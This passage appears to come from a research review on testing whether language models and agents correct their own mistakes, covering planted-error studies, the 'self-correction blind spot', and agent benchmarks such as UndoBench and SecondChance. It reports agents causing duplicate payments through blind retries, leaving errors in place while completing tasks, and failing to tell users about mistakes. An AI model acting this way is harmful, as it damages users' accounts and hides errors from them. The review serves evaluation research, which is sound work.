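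That result is hard to reconcile with any general claim that models cannot correct themselves, but it fits Kamoi and colleagues' exception for tasks that are easier to check than to do. Stav and colleagues also compared subjects within a hard reasoning benchmark and found larger average gains where two other language models had rated the answers as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). This correlation is only a rough guide because gains were again measured as the change in accuracy, which depends on the models' starting accuracy.

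The results were quite different on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4% after review. The published counts imply that it corrected about 16% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 27% of its right ones, so nearly a fifth of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept only about 23% of its few right answers. When questions are this far beyond a model, reviewing an answer seems to be largely guessing again.

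A coding agent would meet both kinds of situation. If the faulty date function converts one known format to another, the model can check its output against the specification. But if the fault comes from misunderstanding what the billing department wanted, rereading the code may only produce another guess. An evaluator would therefore want to measure the two rates on tasks that are about as easy for a model to check as the intended work. The test is then less general than Hubinger's sentence implied, but still much smaller than a full end-to-end evaluation.

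### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

Li's "error depth hypothesis" is that the errors that remain as models improve are harder to fix. In Li's study, DeepSeek-Chat answered 94% of the school mathematics problems correctly at first and GPT-3.5 answered 66%, but on review DeepSeek-Chat corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. Li proposes that weaker models often make arithmetic mistakes, which they can spot on a second look, while stronger models fail by misunderstanding the problem and repeat the misunderstanding on review.

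If this is right, an isolated test could be misleading. A model could get better at correcting each kind of error and still score lower than the previous generation, because it would no longer make the easy errors. A developer might then take the lower score as a sign that scaffolding would add little.

The evidence is thin, however. DeepSeek's correction rate is based on only 30 errors, so its 95% confidence interval of 6% to 35% overlaps with those of both weaker models. Li also had each model classify its own errors, reporting that 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation mistakes, against 22% of DeepSeek's. But DeepSeek's three percentages (44, 33 and 22) cannot come from 30 errors, though they would fit a sample of nine. The difference in correction rates was larger when Li allowed up to three rounds, with GPT-3.5 correcting 68% of its errors and DeepSeek 20%. However, Li describes this score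 as the highest correction rate reached across the rounds and applied it only to wrong answers, which favours a model that keeps changing its answer.

Other data do not show the pattern. Across Yang and colleagues' eleven models, accuracy on first answers to GSM8K, the source of Li's problems, was almost unrelated to the correction rate (a rank correlation of about 0.05). On Stav and colleagues' satisfiability problems, models with better first scores generally fixed a larger share of their errors: about 50% for Mistral Large, 68% for DeepSeek V3.1, and all of the very few that Gemini 3 Pro made. The hypothesis could still hold for some kinds of problem. Difficulty probably plays some part, since on any fixed set of questions the strongest model's errors come from the hardest ones. A fairer comparison would give each model questions hard enough that all the models miss about the same share,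 then compare how many errors each one fixes.

### How training changes the result

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. Kamoi and colleagues found that training worked where earlier attempts with prompts had failed, although many of the methods relied on 100,000 or more examples. Yang and colleagues report that changing the format of the examples was enough to improve both rates at once. Ordinary training shows the model a question and teaches it the right answer. Their version also shows it an earlier answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that the model learns when to keep that answer.

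Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead used a reinforcement learning method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model attempts each problem twice and receives extra reward for improving on its first attempt. Without that extra reward, a model can earn the same reward by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Before the training, a second attempt lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 11 points, and afterwards it raised accuracy by about 4 points.

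A low score on a review test is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could do after a modest amount of further training. This relates to Hubinger's earlier argument that evaluators should fine-tune a model on the task before concluding that it lacks a capability. Here they would train the model to correct its own errors, and if it still scored badly, they would have much better grounds for reassurance. This test would also cost considerably more than running a few prompts.

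### The review prompt as a scaffold

A review prompt is a small scaffold. Something outside the model has to supply the prompt, control whether the model sees its own criticism, and stop the process after a set number of rounds. The experiments above varied each of these and got different results. Even a small addition can change the results, as the word "Wait" did in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). But this scaffold is small enough for an evaluator to publish in full and hold fixed across models, which is an advantage over comparing two agents whose software differs in many ways.

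Krueger's objection about undiscovered elicitation techniques still applies, but searching over short prompts takes much less work than searching over whole scaffolds. An evaluator can search for a prompt on one set of questions and report the rates on another. If a model cannot repair its work even when it has a reliable description of its error, a better review prompt is unlikely to help much, so the evaluator has little reason to keep searching.

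A more serious problem is that many current models check their work before they give a first answer. Lee and colleagues examined this in DeepSeek-R1. The model's first-turn reasoning contained many phrases associated with checking and changing course. These phrases became much rarer from the second turn on, and the reasoning became about 70% shorter. In one case the model reread its earlier solution, found it consistent and left it unchanged. The −0.1-point change reported for DeepSeek-R1 therefore measures the effect of a further review after the model has already done most of its checking.

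Suppose a reasoning model makes a mistake on 20 of 100 problems and repairs 15 of them before it answers. The experimenter sees five wrong answers. If the model fixes one of these when asked to review its work, its measured correction rate is 20%, although it has repaired 16 of its 20 mistakes. A model that made 20 mistakes and repaired none before answering would score 25% by fixing five on review. The test would then rank the first model lower, even though it corrected more of its mistakes. For Hubinger's threshold, underestimating a model's ability to correct itself is the more dangerous error.

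Running the same model with its reasoning mode off would expose more of its first mistakes, but it would also remove the planning and calculation done in the reasoning. Counting phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" doesn't reliably measure correction either, since a model can write them when it has made no mistake and can also fix mistakes without them. To measure correction inside the reasoning, an experimenter has to know that the reasoning contains a mistake and where the mistake first occurs.

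## Experiments that plant a mistake in the model's reasoning

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, basing each piece on all the text before it. An experimenter can therefore write the start of an answer, include a mistake, and have the model continue as if it had written that start itself. The experimenter then knows what the mistake is and where it occurs, which a review of a finished answer doesn't reveal. The experimenter can also give every model the same mistake, so a strong model isn't tested only on the hardest errors, as it may be when it reviews its own.

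*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime, and she has worked 45 hours. The planted text correctly gives $400 for the first 40 hours but then uses a multiplier of 1.5 for overtime, or $15 an hour. A model that uses this rate will answer $475. Llama 3.3 70B instead noted that the multiplier in the problem is 1.2, recalculated the rate as $12 and reached the right answer, $460.

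Models can also repair an error silently or late. In another problem, the planted mistake was to subtract two people's weights when the question asked for their total, and Gemma 2 27B wrote the correct sum after the minus sign without mentioning the error. Qwen 2.5 72B carried a wrong discount through to a final price before it flagged the mistake and started again. Counting correct final answers gives credit for all three repairs, but a tester who looks for an explicit correction would miss Gemma's.

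### The self-correction blind spot

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui used this design to separate two explanations for an uncorrected error. The model may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui tested each error in the same words twice, once in the model's own partial answer and once in the user's message. A model that fixes the error only in the user's message has the knowledge to fix it.

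The benchmark contains three sets of questions:

- 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 with a planted answer of 3
- 1,313 school mathematics problems, with one mistake that GPT-4.1 wrote into each solution
- 448 harder mathematics problems, with genuine mistakes from solutions by language models

The table shows how often 14 open models, all running without extended reasoning, reached the right final answer.

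| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own answer | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own answer, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the "self-correction blind spot" and defines it for each model as:

blind spot = 1 − (success after an error in its own answer) / (success after the same error in the user's message)

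On school mathematics, the averages in the table give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. Across all the models and question sets, the average blind spot is 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced it by 89.3%.

These averages cover models that performed very differently. Llama 4 Scout fixed 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own answers, while Qwen3-32B fixed one out of 286. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, fixed 65.5% of its planted errors in school mathematics but only 42.7% of the trivial ones. It clearly can produce the right answers to the trivial questions, because it fixed 99.7% of the same errors in user messages. The model may stop after "The answer is 3" because that already looks complete.

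The published scores only moderately support the idea that self-correction is a single ability. When the 14 models are ranked by how often they recovered from errors in their own answers, the rank correlations between question sets are about 0.48 to 0.70, slightly lower than those from Yang and colleagues' review prompts. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, ranked first on school mathematics but eighth on the harder problems.

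Because the blind spot is a ratio, it can also shrink when a model gets worse at fixing errors in user messages. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. Most of this drop reflected real improvement. On school mathematics, the model's success rate after errors in its own answers rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. But its success rate after errors in user messages fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which further reduced the blind spot. Evaluators should therefore report both rates as well as the ratio.

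### Why another study found robust correction

Silver and colleagues came to a much more optimistic conclusion, describing self-correction as robust across a range of open models. Each of their models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution (roughly 75 words). Llama 3.1 405B then introduced one error, such as a changed number or operator, and the original model finished the solution. In another version, every model continued from the same faulty opening, which Llama 3.1 405B had written. The results on school mathematics, in percent of right final answers, were:

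| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in the shared opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. A rough equivalent of the blind spot can be calculated from Silver and colleagues' results by dividing a model's success rate after an error in its own opening by its success rate with no planted error, then subtracting from one. For the five models without reasoning training, this averages 75%, close to the 79% from *Self-Correction Bench* on school mathematics. Silver and colleagues emphasise that models often recover without prompting,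 while Tsui emphasises that they could do so much more often. Silver and colleagues' overall results also look better because they include two reasoning models. Scoring explains little of the difference, since both studies count right final answers.

Studies plant different kinds of error. Many of those planted by Silver and colleagues contradict a number in the question, so the model can find them by rereading the question. Others lead to absurd results. After a planted error about the size of a building, Llama 3.3 70B calculated that 67.5 flats were occupied, noted that half a flat was impossible and went back to the question. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be artificially easy to correct. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) used five kinds, including missing steps, wrong unit conversions and false claims attributed to experts.

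The choice of error can change which model looks better. Both studies tested Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B on problems from the same school mathematics collection. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Qwen recovered from 58.0% of the errors in its own answers and Llama from 27.5%. In the other study, which used shared openings, Llama did somewhat better, at 46.4% to Qwen's 39.0%.

The style of the planted text also affects how often a model recovers. QwQ recovered far less often from the shared opening than from its own, and Silver and colleagues found that it often failed to begin its usual self-checking when the opening was in another model's style. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also reports that changes of style can impair a reasoning model's recovery. Comparisons that give every model identical text can therefore put some models at a disadvantage.

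### Changing the label on a false claim

A scaffold labels each piece of text in a model's context as coming from the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much this label matters. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

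The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of them, at least one outside label raised the rate by a statistically significant amount. The largest increase in each of these 10 ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. On mathematics, the memory label raised the rate from 0% to 86.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 16.7% to 70.0% for Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 53.3% to 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.

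Repeating the claim might help only by drawing the model's attention to it. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning, which raised the rate only to 23.3%. The message's system role does not fully explain the effect either. When they kept that role but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense word, Qwen flagged the claim 30.0% of the time, no more often than when they just put the claim in brackets. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on a word that identifies the claim as retrieved from elsewhere.

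The experiment's large numbers are also weaker evidence about repair than they appear, because the labels mainly changed whether the models acknowledged the error. With no outside label, Qwen already reached the right final answer in 76.7% of cases and Llama in 70.0%, usually without mentioning the false claim. None of the labels changed these figures significantly. Llama's final accuracy was lower under the memory label, at 56.7%, but with 30 problems this could be chance. Acknowledging the error can still matter in a scaffold, because an agent that silently recalculates a wrong figure saved in its notes leaves the wrong copy there for later steps.

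Chen and colleagues kept only problems where the model had failed to flag the error over two turns, so their rates don't show how common such failures are. A scaffold's instructions can reverse the benefit of an outside label. In a separate test, Qwen adopted a false claim from memory only 3.3% of the time under neutral instructions, but 70% of the time when told to treat the memory as true and not verify it.

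### Ability and triggering

If one word or label can change the score this much, the test measures whether something triggers correction as well as whether the model can do it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off recovered from an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own answers across the three sets, and from 79.3% with "Wait" added. An evaluator who ran only the plain test would conclude that the model can hardly correct itself, but a scaffold developer could disprove this by adding that word. A low score is therefore weak evidence of inability, which is a serious problem for Hubinger's threshold.

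Trying several triggers would help, but an evaluator can't know when the list is complete. Tsui found that the internal activity of two small models differed consistently between errors in the model's own answer and errors in the user's message. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B's activity towards the pattern for user messages raised its recovery rate on its own school mathematics errors from 1.9% to 31.4%. "Wait" also improved correction but hardly affected this pattern, so there seem to be at least two separate ways to trigger the ability, and there may well be others.

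Developers are better placed than outsiders to run these tests because most closed models' public interfaces don't let users write the beginning of the model's answer, and only someone with the model's weights can alter its internal activity. Developers' access lets them search for triggers more thoroughly, but it doesn't fully answer Krueger's objection about undiscovered techniques.

Measuring what a model does by default also makes sense. An agent normally continues from its own earlier output, with no "Wait" added after a mistake unless the scaffold's developer has arranged it. Someone deciding whether to rely on an existing agent needs to know how it behaves without that help.

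The scaffold also has no way to identify wrong steps, so it would have to add "Wait" after correct steps too. The errors in *Self-Correction Bench* and those that Chen and colleagues relabelled were all real, so neither experiment measures the false-revision rate for these triggers. On a long task, where most steps are correct, even a low rate could cancel out the benefit.

An evaluator could report the model's default correction rate alongside the best rate found with any trigger, and measure false revisions under both conditions. The difference between the two rates would roughly estimate how much a very simple scaffold could add. That is closer to what Hubinger wanted than a single score from a review prompt. But none of these three studies tested whether the difference predicts the gains from fuller scaffolds.

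### Reasoning models

Tsui found that reasoning models had small and sometimes negative blind spots. A negative blind spot means that the model recovered more often from errors in its own answers than from errors in user messages. Qwen3-32B's average recovery rate was 89.4% with its reasoning mode on and 4.5% with it off. DeepSeek-R1 explicitly rejected the false claim in all 57 of Chen and colleagues' trials with it. Planting an error in school mathematics probably does little to distinguish strong reasoning models from one another.

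Reasoning training doesn't always remove the need for a trigger. Qwen3-30B with reasoning enabled flagged only 53.3% of the false claims in its own reasoning, and the memory label raised this to 83.3%. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined the models' own failures. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, reasoning models reached the right answer after a detected failure two to three times as often as ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, the ordinary models recovered more often.

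A right answer after a planted error also doesn't prove that the model corrected anything. It may have ignored the faulty text and solved the problem from the beginning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly despite an injected error. One version of its test distinguishes these explanations by hiding the original question, so the model has only the faulty reasoning to work from. The distinction matters for the coding agent because starting the calculation again would not undo a bad edit already in the date function.

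### Planted and natural errors

A model may never make the mistakes that an experimenter plants. Tsui checked this by showing three small models their own errors in a user message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 6.4% of its own errors on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 89.5% of the errors that GPT-4.1 had planted in school mathematics.

This gap exaggerates the difference between planted and natural errors, because many of Qwen's own errors came from much harder problems. Without the two hardest groups of problems, its rate was 12.5%. A model's own errors also come from problems it has just failed, while an experimenter can plant an error in a problem the model would otherwise solve. Even so, the result suggests that a better trigger would repair only a small share of these models' real mistakes. Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% range as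 a lower bound on the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch, and cautions that the 64.5% average reflects the controlled design and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes four open models' failures to self-correct mainly to poor monitoring as they write. Inserting expressions of uncertainty steered the models away from wrong lines of reasoning, but they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error's location was known.

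Training can widen the gap between how well a model corrects planted errors and how well it corrects its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers inserted errors into reasoning and trained a model to recognise and correct them. The model learned to reliably correct the inserted errors but not the ones it tended to make itself, even though the inserted errors covered the range of real ones. A developer who trained a model this way could therefore raise its score on a planted-error test without making it much better at correcting its own work.

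An evaluator can make planted errors more realistic. Silver and colleagues suggest choosing wrong continuations to which the model assigns high probability, which requires access to its probabilities. A simpler method would be to have the model attempt each problem many times, select the problems it usually solves, and cut off its failed attempts just after the first mistake. The mistakes would then be the model's own, on problems it can solve. Someone would still have to locate the first mistake in every failed attempt, which would take more work than having another model insert an error.

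## Experiments that make an agent continue after a mistake

An agent's mistake can change a file, a booking or a bank balance, so a test of recovery has to recreate the agent's environment as well as its history. The experimenter restores a checkpoint from just after the mistake and lets a model continue. The model still runs in a scaffold, but if every model uses the same one, a better scaffold can't be the reason one model recovers more often than another.

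This kind of test also gives every model a mistake to correct. In ordinary end-to-end runs, a strong model may make too few mistakes for an evaluator to learn how it handles them. To supply the mistakes, some experimenters inject a fault into a run that was going well, while others collect mistakes from agents' real attempts.

### Comparing runs with and without a fault

*UndoBench* runs each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with an injected fault. The main study used 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or copying files between storage services, and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Across 2,880 pairs of runs, the agents completed 2,406 of the fault-free runs (83.5%). They completed 1,124 of the runs with a fault, and in each of those pairs the fault-free twin had also succeeded. The benchmark's main score is the conditional recovery rate:

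conditional recovery = recoveries among runs whose fault-free twin succeeded / all runs whose fault-free twin succeeded = 1,124 / 2,406 = 46.7%

Dividing by all 2,880 pairs would give 39.0%, because that counts 474 tasks the agent couldn't do even without a fault as failures to recover. The choice of denominator matters more when agents differ in general ability. Suppose agent A completes 90 of 100 tasks normally and 45 with a fault, while agent B completes 50 normally and 40 with a fault. If each agent's completed tasks with a fault are all ones it also completes normally, A's conditional recovery rate is 50% and B's is 80%, although A completes more tasks in both conditions.

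A successful twin doesn't prove that the agent can always do the task. If an agent completes a task in 80% of its attempts by chance, its conditional recovery rate would be about 80% even if the fault were harmless. This is a small problem in the main study because, for 9 of the 12 workflows, the agents either always or never succeeded in runs without a fault.

### Lost acknowledgements and duplicate payments

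Every fault in the main study was a lost acknowledgement. In the subscription task, the payment service charges the customer but the agent sees only an error, so retrying may charge the customer twice. When the agents simply retried, 53.3% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate effect. On the subscription task, retrying succeeded in 40% of runs and caused a duplicate in the other 60%.

Software engineers often prevent retries from causing duplicates by attaching a label to each request, so that the server can recognise a repeat and ignore it. With these labels, recovery on the subscription and wire-transfer tasks rose to 100%. But only three of the 12 workflows had servers that recognised the labels. A few others were protected in other ways, such as by a database that rejected a second copy of the same change. On five workflows with neither protection, every retry caused a duplicate.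 Overall, the labels raised conditional recovery from 42.8% to 53.5%. Because there were so few workflows, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is wide, from 0 to 24 percentage points.

In a follow-up with two much newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the result depended heavily on the server. The models' conditional recovery rate was 21.5% with simple retries and 33.2% with labels that only some servers recognised. When the researchers made every server detect repeats, without changing the models, the rate rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates.

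The timing of the fault also matters. In four workflows, the researchers interrupted the operation before it changed anything, partway through the change, or after the change but before the confirmation arrived. The table gives the newer models' conditional recovery rates.

| Recovery method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
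| Retry with a label | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Retrying is safe if nothing has changed, so checking first adds nothing. Recovering from an interruption partway through is much harder because the agent has to clean up an incomplete change. In the Git workflow, for example, an interrupted operation left behind a lock file, which made Git fail when the agent continued. Checking first helped on only one of the four workflows when the interruption came partway through.

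The main study's design also favored caution too much. Every fault was a lost acknowledgement, so the operation had always gone through and holding back was always safe. With the Llama models, the method that checked first and held back when it couldn't tell recovered in every pair whose fault-free run had succeeded. A more informative test would mix lost acknowledgements with requests that never arrived, and return the same error message for both.

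These results are weak evidence about the models' own judgement. Faults raised the average number of tool calls per run from 1.54 to 2.40, but calls to the model rose only from 2.04 to 2.32, so most of the retries seem to have come from scaffold code. The simple-retry results also put Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 well below two small Llama models (21.5% against 42.8%), which would be odd if the scores measured skill at recovery. UndoBench's method of comparing twins is useful for an isolated test, but its recovery scores mainly reflect the retry rule and the server.

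### Restarting agents from natural mistakes

An agent's own bad decision often produces no error message. If a customer-service agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool still reports success. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) builds a benchmark from such mistakes and contrasts it with several benchmarks that insert the error, including CRITICTOOL, which adds tool errors to recorded runs, and Hell or High Water, which makes functions fail. Those benchmarks test how an agent responds to a problem in its tools, and the agent usually gets a sign that something is wrong.

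To collect natural mistakes, the researchers had ten open-weight models (anyone can download the weights) attempt tasks from three existing benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent helps a simulated customer of a phone company or bank. BFCL gives the agent a series of scripted requests that require tool calls, and AppWorld has it use simulated personal apps. Software compared 4,568 attempts with reference solutions and flagged 1,886 suspicious changes. The final set has 129 checkpoints, each saved immediately after one error. Some came from successful attempts, since an agent can damage something and still complete its task.

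Twelve models continued from these checkpoints with four levels of help, for a total of 5,760 continuations:

- **Unaided:** the model sees only the history.
- **Notified:** a note adds that an earlier action was a mistake.
- **Localised:** the note also identifies the action.
- **Plan-assisted:** the model gets a description of the error and guidance on repairing it, including a tested way to undo it if one is known.

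The scorer checks separately whether the agent corrected the error, left other protected data intact and completed the task. A complete recovery requires all three. If there is a user, the agent must also tell them about the error, follow the company's policy and make no false claims. The table gives the correction rate, then the complete recovery rate, in percent.

| Model | Unaided | Notified | Localised | Plan-assisted |
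|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21 / 16 | 21 / 15 | 27 / 16 | 43 / 27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 16 / 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2 / 1 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 12 / 9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 14 / 3 |
| All 12 models | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 5 |

The two GPT models didn't run the AppWorld tasks, where recovery with a plan was rarest, so the table somewhat exaggerates their lead over the other models. On τ²-bench, which all 12 models ran, GPT-6.1-sol still completed 34% of recoveries with a plan, and no other model completed more than 5%.

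Telling most models that there was an error, or exactly where it was, made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with Tyen and colleagues' finding that models corrected reasoning errors better when they knew the location. The discrepancy may arise because the notes only identify an action as a mistake and don't include an instruction to fix it. The plan adds both the instruction and a method for the repair, so the experiment can't separate a model that doesn't know how to repair the error from one that doesn't take the note as a reason to act. A fifth condition, with the location and a plain instruction to repair the error, would help distinguish the two.

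In a smaller study that repeated 18 τ²-bench checkpoints three times, GPT-5.5 corrected none of the 54 errors unaided, only one when told which action was wrong, and 29 with a plan. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 27 unaided. A developer who had measured only unaided correction would have seen the rate rise from zero to 50% between the two models and missed that GPT-5.5 could already make many of the repairs. The same problem arises with the word "Wait" in Self-Correction Bench.

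The models might also have performed better with more reasoning. The researchers ran GPT-5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and the two gpt-oss models with low reasoning effort, and turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3. Turning on reasoning greatly improved Qwen3-32B's recovery from planted errors. The gain might be much smaller for repairing a customer's account, which is a different task, but an evaluator can't assume that the unaided rates in SecondChance are the models' best performance.

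### Errors that cannot be fixed

A low recovery rate could mean that agents miss repairs or that no repair exists. Dokme and colleagues therefore tried to determine whether each error was fixable before testing any model. They counted an error as fixable only after running a sequence of permitted actions from the checkpoint and confirming that it corrected the error. They counted an error as impossible to fix if the environment's code showed that no available operation could restore the required state. They found 57 fixable errors and 15 impossible ones, and could not classify the other 57.

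The results matched the labels fairly well. No model corrected an error from the impossible group, and the models corrected only four of the unknown ones. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 54% of the 37 fixable errors from τ²-bench and BFCL, compared with 27% of all 75 checkpoints from those benchmarks. Of its 55 failures on the full set, 38 were on errors with no known fix. But every model failed to correct the same 12 of the 57 fixable errors at every level of help, so agents also miss fixes that exist.

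Whether an error counts as impossible to fix depends on how strictly the experimenter defines a repair. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's shares to a watchlist, and the agent bought a share instead. The simulated trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it from the records, so the benchmark classes the error as impossible to fix. A real customer might be satisfied if the agent cancelled the order and explained what had happened, but under the benchmark's main score, that agent would do no better than one that ignored the error.

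For 30 of the BFCL runs, the researchers also checked whether a repair was still possible after each later step. In nine runs, the wrong action itself made repair impossible. In 14, the agent could still have fixed the error at the end, and the remaining seven were unclear. Self-correction can't help in those nine runs, but a scaffold that asks for approval before irreversible actions could prevent the error. A low self-correction score therefore doesn't limit how much scaffolding might help.

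### Correcting the error and completing the task

Task success was a poor guide to recovery. In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 continuations that completed the task left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. In the repeated τ²-bench runs, GPT-5.5 completed 36 of 54 tasks unaided without correcting any errors. An end-to-end evaluation would count these runs as successes and miss the uncorrected errors, which the isolated test detects.

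Agents can also correct an error and still fail the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors in τ²-bench, more than any other open-weight model, but met the user's request in none of those runs. On BFCL, GPT-6.1-sol corrected more errors than Gemma-4-31B with a plan (43% against 30%) but completed fewer recoveries (19% against 24%). Evaluators should therefore use the correction rate to measure whether a model can correct an error, and the rate of complete recovery to measure whether it can finish the task afterward.

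In 13 of the 84 plan-assisted BFCL runs in which an agent corrected the error, it later undid the correction. In a separate test, the researchers corrected the error themselves before the model took over, and the models undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. A benchmark that stopped at the first successful repair would not detect these reversals.

Models also had to tell the user about the mistake, and some did so far more often than others. On the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol told the user in 74% of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the user in 61% of its runs but corrected none of the errors.

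The rule for how an agent should behave towards the user can greatly change its score. When GPT-6.1-sol knew where the error was, it completed 32 of 54 recoveries in the repeated τ²-bench runs, usually fixing the problem before explaining it. Only two would have counted if the scorer had required it to explain the error and get the user's agreement before making the change. When its plan included an instruction to ask first, 43 of its 44 complete recoveries would still have counted under this rule. The stricter rule therefore mostly measures whether the agent was told to ask, not whether it can repair the error.

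### Continuing from another model's mistake

SecondChance tests self-correction only in part. The ten open-weight models made all of the original mistakes, and each model then continued from the same checkpoints, so most runs started from another model's mistake. GPT-6.1-sol made none of these mistakes, so its 16% recovery rate measures how well it repairs weaker models' mistakes when they appear in its history as its own actions. Its own mistakes may be subtler, and they may come from misunderstandings that it would repeat when reviewing its work.

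Shared checkpoints give every model the same problem to repair, as planted errors do. But the history may be in a style unfamiliar to the model. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, this often kept QwQ from doing its usual checking. Ideally, an evaluator would test models on both shared checkpoints and their own mistakes, and compare the results.

Hu and colleagues tested agents on their own errors in CUA-Recovery. Six desktop agents resumed their own failed runs up to 25 steps after the decisive mistake, with no warning. At every starting point, each agent recognised a problem in the earlier work in at most 44.0% of runs and fully completed at most 25.5% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest recognition rate when it resumed five steps after the mistake, but it completed none of the tasks from that point.

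Recognising the error was only weakly associated with fixing it. On average, 15.6% of runs passed the final check when the agent had recognised the error, and 12.2% passed when it had not. The researchers report that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged, or repaired only some of its consequences. However, the recognition score covers only the first three passages of reasoning after the restart. Some agents counted as unaware may have noticed the error later and repaired it, which would make the difference look smaller than it was.

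Hu and colleagues' completion figures also appear inconsistent. They define a case as complete if at least one of three runs succeeds, and report that GPT 5.5 completed between 18.9% and 25.5% of cases. But they also report that more than 31% of its individual runs passed the final check, whether or not it recognised the error. The share of cases with at least one success in three runs can't be lower than the share of individual runs that succeed. Either the two results use different standards of success or, as a passage in the appendix suggests, a case had to succeed in all three runs. The finding that recovery was difficult holds either way, but the exact rate is uncertain.

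The scaffold may also have made later recovery harder. The agents kept only the 20 most recent steps in their context, so a run restarted 25 steps after the mistake no longer included the screenshot that showed it. When the restart point moved from 20 to 25 steps after the mistake, GPT 5.5's recognition rate rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. The researchers suggest that the consequences become easier to see as the cause drops out of the context. This is plausible, but the results at 25 steps also come from a smaller and different set of failures.

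*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for GUI-RobustEval, a set of 1,216 desktop cases built from real agents' mistakes. Each agent took control at a point up to five steps after the mistake. Success rates fell when agents took control later, from 55.1% to 33.5% for Qwen3-VL-Plus. Here too, the agents mostly inherited other agents' errors, and the researchers had to convert the histories into each agent's own format.

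One comparison in GUI-RobustEval seems to separate noticing an error from repairing it. GPT 5.1 recognised 33.9% of errors alone and 34.6% with Jedi-7B, a model that locates the right place to click on the screen. At the shortest distance, however, it completed 23.4% of tasks alone and 55.8% with Jedi-7B. Bu and colleagues attribute this difference to more effective recovery actions, given similar awareness of errors.

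The difference may have little to do with recovery. The paper describes its shortest distance in two incompatible ways, once as the point just after the mistake and once as a correct history. If the history was correct, the 55.8% is evidence only that GPT 5.1 uses a computer much better with help in clicking. Its success fell by about half between the shortest and longest distances, to 11.2% alone and 29.1% with Jedi-7B, so the extra model would have improved general performance but barely changed the proportion of success lost after an error. A comparison with a fault-free twin, as in UndoBench, would avoid this ambiguity.

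### Whether recovery is one ability

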